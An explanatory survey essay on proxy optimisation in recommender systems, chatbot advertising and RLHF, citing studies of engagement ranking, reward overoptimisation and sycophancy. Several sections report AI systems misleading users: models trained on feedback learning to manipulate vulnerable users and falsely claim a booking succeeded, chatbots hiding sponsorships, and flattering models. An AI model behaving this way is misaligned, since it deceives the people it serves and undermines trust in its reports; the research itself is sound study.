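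If she can't tell which shops are bad for her, the one that sells 45 will make more money and outlast the one that stops at 15. Selection then spreads the worse proxy. John and colleagues suggest that a proxy failure may persist because the pressures that would normally correct it are weak. For example, a shop with no competitors could keep a harmful measure for years.

This kind of selection also optimises a proxy. Survival is a noisy measure of how well a shop serves its customers, so some survivors will only have been lucky. Selection also needs a variety of shops and enough time for the bad ones to fail, and their customers are poorly served in the meantime. It offers no protection when every shop uses the same measure, or when the first serious failure is irreversible.

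## What happens when a system is optimised for purchases, clicks or time spent?

A large online shop or social network has far more items than anyone could look through, so it uses a recommender system, a program that chooses which ones each person sees. The company seldom knows whether people were glad to see those items, so it trains the system on what they clicked, bought and watched.

### From a click to a ranking

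The process begins with a log. Each time an app shows someone an item, it records what she did next, such as liking it, replying, buying it or scrolling past. Engineers use millions of these records to train a model that predicts how likely a given person is to take each action on a given item, including items she has never seen. The app multiplies each predicted probability $P_k$ by a weight $w_k$ that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

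$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k P_k.$$

The system shows a user the items with the highest scores and logs her reactions. Engineers then train the next version of the model on those reactions.

A feed's ranking depends as much on the weight given to each kind of engagement as on the predictions of engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement. The weights that Twitter published that month included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, whether friendly or furious, and −369 for reporting a tweet. Suppose a reader has a 20 per cent chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. On those two actions, the photo scores about 0.17. A provocative political tweet that she has a 4 per cent chance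 of liking and a 4 per cent chance of replying to scores 0.56. If there is also a one in a thousand chance that she will report the tweet, its score falls to 0.19, which still places it above the photo.

Each round also changes the data available for the next. The app gets no reactions to items it doesn't show, so a poor early prediction can keep an item hidden unless the company deliberately shows some low-ranked items. People who post things also notice which posts spread, and they write more like them.

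### When a longer visit is worth less

Many people regret the time they spend on these platforms, and one explanation is that companies put advertising revenue first. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the problem would arise even at a company that only wanted to make its users happy, if it judged their happiness by their behaviour. The paper compares such a company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it was hoping someone would take it away.

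In the model, each user has two sets of preferences. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app, while her impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of her. After each item there is a probability $q$ that her reflective self still wants more, so on average she wants $1/(1-q)$ items. Each of these is worth $\bar v$ to her on average, and takes time that she could have spent on something worth $W$.

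Once she has had enough, she may still not leave. Each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to her impulsive self, and if it does, she goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the moreishness of the content. It adds an average of $p/(1-p)$ items to her visit, which bring her nothing and still cost her $W$ each. Her expected engagement $T$ and the expected net value $S$ of a visit are therefore

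$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, she doesn't open the app. For example, suppose she wants five items on average ($q = 0.8$), each worth 3 to her, and the time each one takes would be worth 1 to her if spent on something else.

| Moreishness ($p$) | Items she consumes | Net value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
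| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As the content becomes harder to stop consuming, the company sees a user's visits grow from 5 items to 14, while the value of a visit to her falls from 10 to 1. Her engagement peaks at 15 items, when a visit is worth nothing to her. If the content becomes any harder to stop consuming, she quits, and the company loses one of its heaviest users without warning.

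Visits could also have grown to 14 items because the content held her reflective interest for longer. With no moreishness, a visit of that length would be worth 28 to her. The company can't tell this case from the bad one by measuring how long she stays.

Suppose that items become more valuable as they become more moreish, so that $\bar v$ rises from 3 towards 4 as $p$ goes from 0 towards 1. She is then best off with a moreishness of about 0.55, where a visit is worth 11.5. But engagement keeps rising as moreishness increases well past that point, until she consumes nearly 20 items and gains nothing.

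Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most valuable to a user, it must either be more moreish than the most valuable content or give her less per item but hold her interest for longer. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly as good for her as maximising value. Whether engagement is a good proxy therefore depends on the platform's content.

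The model assumes that the user's reflective preferences are the ones that count, and that she correctly predicts how a typical visit will go. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay could keep coming back to an app that makes her worse off, so the threat of losing her would restrain the company less than the table suggests.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Milli and colleagues compared engagement on Twitter with what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

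Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. But the participants rated the ranked feed's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated the political ones 0.18 lower. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier, so the ranking seems to have selected for strong feelings, and for anger most of all. The extra time people spend on the ranked feed is therefore poor evidence that they want more of what it contains.

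The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but it was less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking posts by what people say they want might therefore show them less anger but also less disagreement. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

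The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The simulated feed had very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter had already selected about half of them for engagement. The audit recorded reactions to single tweets rather than lasting changes. In an experiment around the 2020 American election, researchers moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political sides. But those users spent much less time on the platforms, which helps explain why companies keep their ranking algorithms.

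### Language models that compete for an audience

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among existing items, a language model can write new ones, and developers can train it on whichever versions people prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in this way. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of twenty characters, who read two versions of each text and chose one.

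El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one trained each model on the versions that most of the characters chose. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what the characters thought of each version. They instructed the models to stay truthful, then used GPT-4o to check the texts for misrepresentation and other harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model beat the original in 55.9 per cent of comparisons instead of 50.

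| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The share of Qwen's campaign statements containing populist language also rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent.

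El and Zou's abstract gives these changes as relative increases, which makes them look larger. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. That is a real deterioration, but the same training made Llama's posts more accurate. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent, the larger gain of the two, raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent.

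Lying can't explain most of Llama's 5.9-point gain on the sales task. After training with text feedback, only about three more pitches in every thousand contained a misrepresentation. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many exaggerations, most of the gain came from writing pitches that were more appealing for other reasons.

The simulated audience also limits the result. The characters saw only the competing texts, so they couldn't check a claim, return a disappointing product or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications. When they described the characters with facts such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

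They also showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people. But nobody bought anything, so the experiment can't show whether dishonest pitches would keep selling once customers had received the product.

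### AI agents that shop

Some people now let an AI agent shop for them. They describe what they want, and the agent compares products and buys one. This could spare them tempting packaging and tedious searching, but the agent's choice is also a proxy for the one they would have made.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows. The agents were told to pick a good product for a typical person and earned nothing from the shop's sales. The researchers moved the products around at random and varied their prices, ratings and labels. By their estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it, and GPT-4.1 was about 2.8 times as likely. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference.

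The agents generally preferred lower prices and higher ratings, as a person would, but they made mistakes when the differences were small. When one of several otherwise identical products was only slightly cheaper than the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time. Agents were less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed.

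Sellers can exploit such habits. The researchers had another AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the agents, using data on competitors' sales. In a quarter of the experiments, a single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the agent, although the product was the same.

These models date from 2025. Newer releases made fewer simple errors than older ones but did not improve steadily in every respect. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from preview to official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

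Shopping agents also weaken the objection that El and Zou's experiment used language models in place of human customers. If language models do the buying, they are the real audience, and a seller could train its pitches directly against the agents that will read them.

### Advertising inside chatbots

OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in 2026. By the end of August, it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which presents the ads as a way to keep a free version available. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system interprets what a user is trying to do over several turns of conversation, runs an auction and places a sponsored message. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*,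 advertisers can also send OpenAI data on which ads led to purchases.

OpenAI says it labels ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let them influence those answers. If so, sales affect which ads people see but not what the chatbot tells them. It is also unclear how well the ads generate sales. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that advertising agencies had recently said they weren't seeing results from the ads.

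Researchers have mostly tested a more intrusive arrangement, in which the chatbot itself promotes a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend flights and suggested that they favour certain airlines, which paid the company a commission. In the main test, the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise equivalent one, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent.

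On average, models recommended the expensive flight to apparently well-off users 64 per cent of the time and to poorer users 49 per cent of the time. They often did not disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out in 89 per cent of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98 per cent. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 still recommended it 71 per cent of the time.

The experiment measures how readily a model follows a company's suggestion at a customer's expense. It can't show what training on sales would do, because nobody had trained these models to earn commissions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication on twelve models, reports that a short request from the user, about thirty word fragments long, removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model. The exception was harmful products, and a user who doesn't suspect a bias has little reason to make the request.

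In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, after secretly designating a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, while others talked to a chatbot.

| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
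|---|---|
| High placement on a search page | 22.4% |
| First place in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| A chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% |
| A persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| A persuasive chatbot instructed to hide its intent | 40.7% |

The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these books should have suited readers no better than the rest. Placement alone had little effect, and most of the difference came from what the chatbot said. Labels didn't significantly reduce this difference. Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to an unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias.

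It is harder to tell whether the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and 30 to 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. The persuaded readers therefore didn't value their books measurably less before the sponsorship was revealed, but a choice between a book and a dollar is a coarse test. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns more generally against treating a model's choice of product as a measure of what a person gains from it.

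Engineers who design advertising systems may not count the user's gain at all. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a method for placing ads within a chatbot's answers, and defines social welfare as the combined utility of the advertisers and the platform. The method also aims for ads that fit the conversation, which should exclude some useless ones. But an ad can fit a conversation about holidays and still recommend the more expensive of two identical flights.

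### Keeping users for longer

Companies have a commercial reason to care about more than the next click, since a dissatisfied customer may leave. In 2015 Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described how Google measured this in search advertising. People who saw many poor ads gradually learned to ignore ads, so showing more of them raised revenue at first but lowered it later. Google later halved the number of ads in mobile search, and the researchers estimated that this increased long-term revenue.

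A company can easily miss such effects if its experiments are short. Pandora, an internet radio service, varied the number of ads that almost 35 million listeners heard over 21 months. People listened less when they heard more ads, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have shown.

But retention is a proxy too. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company that maximises engagement avoids driving the user away, yet her visit still ends up worth nothing to her. Good alternatives improve her position. If a rival service raised the value of her time elsewhere from 1 to 2 per item in the example above, she would tolerate an average of only 2.5 unwanted items before quitting, instead of 10. A social network faces less pressure from alternatives when all of its users' friends are on it.

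### Asking users whether they were satisfied

Some companies have changed the score they optimise. In 2012 YouTube began to rank videos by how long people watched instead of how often they clicked, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. It later asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watching time as valuable only if the rating was four or five. Since most people never respond, YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings. This lets viewers' ratings influence how YouTube ranks videos that nobody has rated, but any errors in the predictions also affect the ranking.

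Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check engagement metrics, not to replace them. If changes that lengthen visits also lower satisfaction, the company should rely less on engagement. It could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. The difference between that and how long they did stay estimates $p/(1-p)$, which indicates how moreish the content is. Minimising that difference would be a mistake, because it is zero for people who never open the app. These proposals come from a model, and the paper doesn't test them on a platform.

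Ranking posts by a better measure of what users value can reduce engagement. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict their answers, and moved posts down the feed if the model predicted "bad". This reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then tried and adopted a weaker version, which left more of the bad posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce their visits.

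For a time, Facebook also gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. When it cut the weight to zero, people saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and apparently used the site as much as before, according to internal documents that the Washington Post described in 2021.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the public evidence on ranking in 2024, after a workshop with experts from industry and universities. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement improves user retention, and some evidence that adding surveys and measures of quality improves it further. They also found that changes to ranking rarely affected wellbeing or overall satisfaction enough to detect in a typical experiment. A company may therefore find that a survey-based score improves retention but be unable to tell whether it makes users' lives better.

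For chatbots, the most direct remedy is to limit advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that uses advertising revenue to help fund the quality of its answers. A cap on ads would improve the service if quality stayed fixed, but the platform responds by redesigning what it offers and may spend less on quality. In the paper's numerical example, users are best off with a moderate cap. The example shows that a strict limit could backfire, but the right level for a real chatbot depends on how much its ads distort its answers and how much of the revenue goes into improving them.

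## What does a system learn when it is trained on human approval?

Clicks, sales and time spent are by-products of what people do for their own reasons. Chatbot developers can instead ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train the chatbot to give more answers like the preferred ones. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People's approval is still a proxy for whether an answer does anyone any good, though it seems better than those other measures because people have at least thought about the answers they compare. Training can also turn a slight preference among these people into a fixed habit in the chatbot.

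### Fitting a reward model

A rater sees a question $x$ and two answers, $a$ and $b$, and picks the better one. Developers assume that each answer has a score $r$, and that the rater is more likely to pick the answer with the higher score:

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 1 point means that $a$ wins 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95 per cent. The scores come from the reward model, which developers adjust to minimise the loss

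$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that the rater chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ is the one she rejected. If the reward model put the chosen answer 1 point ahead, that comparison adds 0.31 to the sum. If it put the chosen answer 1 point behind, the comparison adds 1.31.

Developers then train the chatbot to maximize its score minus the KL penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the chatbot near its starting point, but it can fail when a reward has rare, enormous errors. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one.

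This can amplify mild preferences. Suppose a question has two likely answers, one candid and one flattering, and the original model gives them equally often. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the flattering answer, that answer's fitted score is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model flatters 60 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10}$ to 1, and it flatters 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of raters preferred the candid answer.

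### What a choice between answers reflects

A rater may choose an answer because it would help the person who asked. Her choice can also depend on

- whether the answer agrees with her or praises her
- whether it looks careful, which length, confidence and neat formatting can all suggest
- whether she could find its mistakes in the time she had
- how it made her feel before she had acted on it
- her own tastes, if she is judging an answer to someone else's question
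- what she expects the answer to lead to.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a large set of human comparisons between answers and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's work on hard reading questions and programming tasks. RLHF made the model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points.

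In Wen's experiment people misjudged the answers. But a rater's expectations can distort a reward even when they are entirely correct.

### Means that look like ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine that Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them only as a means to health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

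One might expect a mix-up to be fairly harmless, since an assistant that values Alice's means will at least encourage what she already does. Marklund and colleagues show that it can lead to the worst possible outcome. Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and leads to the instrumental goal.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
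- The terminal goal has a large reward, $M$. The agent then returns to the common state.

A hypothetical hiker loves the view from a summit but dislikes the climb. On each day at home, there is a 1 per cent chance that the weather is good enough for her to set out. The day she spends climbing is worth −1 to her, the next day at the summit is worth 100, and then she is back at home. A full round takes 102 days on average and is worth 99 in total, or about 0.97 a day, which is the best average she can achieve.

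Now an assistant plans her trips. Its reward is correct for home and the summit, but gives 5 points for a day of climbing. The assistant would earn 105 points every 102 days, or about 1 a day, by taking her to the summit whenever it can, but it earns 5 a day by keeping her on the slope. It therefore keeps her there indefinitely, and she loses 1 point a day. Even 1 point for climbing would cause this, although the summit would still be worth a hundred times as much.

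The error does so much damage because she can rarely be at the summit but can always stay on the slope once she has reached it. Marklund and colleagues identify these as the two conditions to look for: a highly rewarding state that the agent can't visit often, and a poorly rewarding state that offers the prospect of high reward and that the agent can occupy all the time.

Ordinary reward learning produces this error without anyone deciding to reward the climb. People judge a situation partly by its value, meaning how well they expect things to go from there. In the hiker's case, with home as the zero point, these are the numbers:

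| | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | −1 | 97.1 |
| Summit | 100 | 99.0 |

The climb has nearly as high a value as the summit because the summit comes next. Suppose the hiker compares two short sequences of events, $h$ and $h'$. Let $R(h)$ be the total reward she gets in $h$ before its last state, and $V(h)$ the value of that last state. In Marklund and colleagues' model, she chooses $h$ with probability

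$$\sigma\big([R(h) + V(h)] - [R(h') + V(h')]\big).$$

The standard method assumes that she adds up the rewards in each sequence and ignores what comes afterwards, so it leaves out both $V$ terms. It can then account for her choice of the slope over home only if she likes being on the slope.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the fitted reward equals the value plus a constant when each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, the comparisons connect all the states, and the data are unlimited. The error comes from the formula, so more data can't correct it. The hiker's assistant would learn that a day of climbing is worth about 97 points more than a day at home, and would leave her on the slope. When the comparisons show longer sequences, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value. The assistant would still leave her there if the mixture were 97 per cent reward and 3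 per cent value.

In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward gave it points for being close to the key.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists may begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then lengthen the time. If the reward model learns to reward these short exercises, the AI can keep earning reward by repeating them, but would stop earning it once the patient was cured and left. The developer would probably notice and correct this, but might then find the AI repeating some other early step.

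Their theorem about slight mixtures applies only to the three-state example. They expect the problem to arise in more complex settings that meet the same two conditions, but have not proved it. They also doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value, which their definition requires.

Rewarding a means can help achieve the end. The simulated agents that searched for food and water did best with a penalty for thirst, although drinking did not directly add to their fitness. But the researchers scored every reward function by the fitness it produced, so they would have rejected one that kept agents at the water instead of finding food. A developer who fits a reward model to users' choices has no comparable way to test whether it serves the users' ends.

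### Pushing a learned reward too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when training relies too heavily on a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised language models against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

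The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks when $\ln d = a/b - 1$. Choosing the best of many answers, without changing the language model, also led to a peak and a decline. Larger reward models generally allowed more optimisation before the decline. Adding a KL penalty gave no better gold score than stopping training earlier.

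These were small models by today's standards, and the gold model was itself a stand-in for people. Later work has found the same shape of curve in other settings. Some developers now skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model's. Smaller models were especially likely to exploit simple features such as an answer's length. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

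Using several reward models and trusting them only where they agree has partly helped. Thomas Coste and colleagues nearly eliminated the decline this way in 2023 when choosing the best of many answers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that year that some failures remained because all the reward models made similar mistakes. The number of comparisons a developer needs is also unclear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

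### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It withdrew the update within days because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

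OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including measures of whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

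Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. The candid reply has the higher weighted total as long as the thumbs signal has less than half the weight of the main one. Above that weight, the flattering reply has the higher total, even though neither signal has changed.

The tests before release relied partly on approval too. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day.

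This is OpenAI's own early assessment. It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed. The episode is better evidence that a trial measuring whether users like a model can't reveal a fault that users like.

### Training on users who can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested a more extreme version by training language models entirely on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users it had made their reservation when the booking system had returned an error.

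In another experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users responded favourably to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of 100 conversations would expect to find about two with a vulnerable user, and might find none.

Williams and Carroll also tried continued safety training and using other language models to filter out bad answers during training. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler. The study shows that training can find such strategies when they work, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often they would work on people.

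### Advice that takes the user's side

Randomised studies have since tested whether people prefer flattering advice and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by comparing 11 language models with people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

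The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

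The table shows how participants who got the supportive reply differed from the others, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

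People rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. After the live chat, they were also 13 per cent more inclined to use the supportive chatbot again. A developer who trained a system on these ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that, without a neutral condition, their experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. They didn't include one because people tended to read neutral replies as support. People unsurprisingly prefer a chatbot that approves of them to one that calls them immoral. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some of those who became more confident may have been right.

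*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In the three-week study of 1,364 Americans, those assigned to a chatbot talked to it every other day about matters such as relationships, careers and habits. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, versus 5.70 for people with the neutral one. This is a small effect on one measure, and the sycophantic group spent just as much time with others and felt no less understood by them.

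In a separate test, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. 54.6 per cent then chose the sycophantic one to continue with. They were more likely to say that it understood them and was easy to talk to than that it gave the best advice. The results of the longer study suggest that training a chatbot on these choices would leave users slightly less satisfied with the people around them.

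### Evidence that flattery does less harm

Not every study supports this picture. Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some consulted an ordinary chatbot, and some consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic.

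The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people who consulted it moved away from their initial leanings, which brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. They also became slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite.

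The more sycophantic version pulled people away from their leanings less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it did not push them further towards those leanings than deciding alone would have. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot.

The two sets of results can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared support with criticism. A flattering adviser can be better than none and worse than a frank one. The subject probably matters too. A chatbot can provide information about investment that a user may not have, but its only information about her quarrel with her sister is what she has typed.

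People also seem to like flattery only up to a point. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study preferred some affirmation to none, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's disliked getting more than an ordinary chatbot gives. Training on approval would then produce moderately flattering models, whose flattery users may find harder to notice than that of extreme ones.

### Companions that people miss

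*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit for warmth. The researchers made five versions of one chatbot by adding different amounts of a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal calculations. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, described feelings and talked about itself as a friend would. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and had them talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

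People rated the friendlier versions as more engaging, by 7.4 points out of 100 on average, but no more helpful. Their appeal also faded, and their lead over the colder versions shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth, partly because people warmed to the colder ones. Moderately friendly versions were the most popular.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. At the end of each week, people with a friendly version were sadder that the conversations were over, by about 6 points. At the end of the month, they were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. About 23 per cent of all participants came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, which resembles the difference between wanting and liking. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one extra person developed this pattern.

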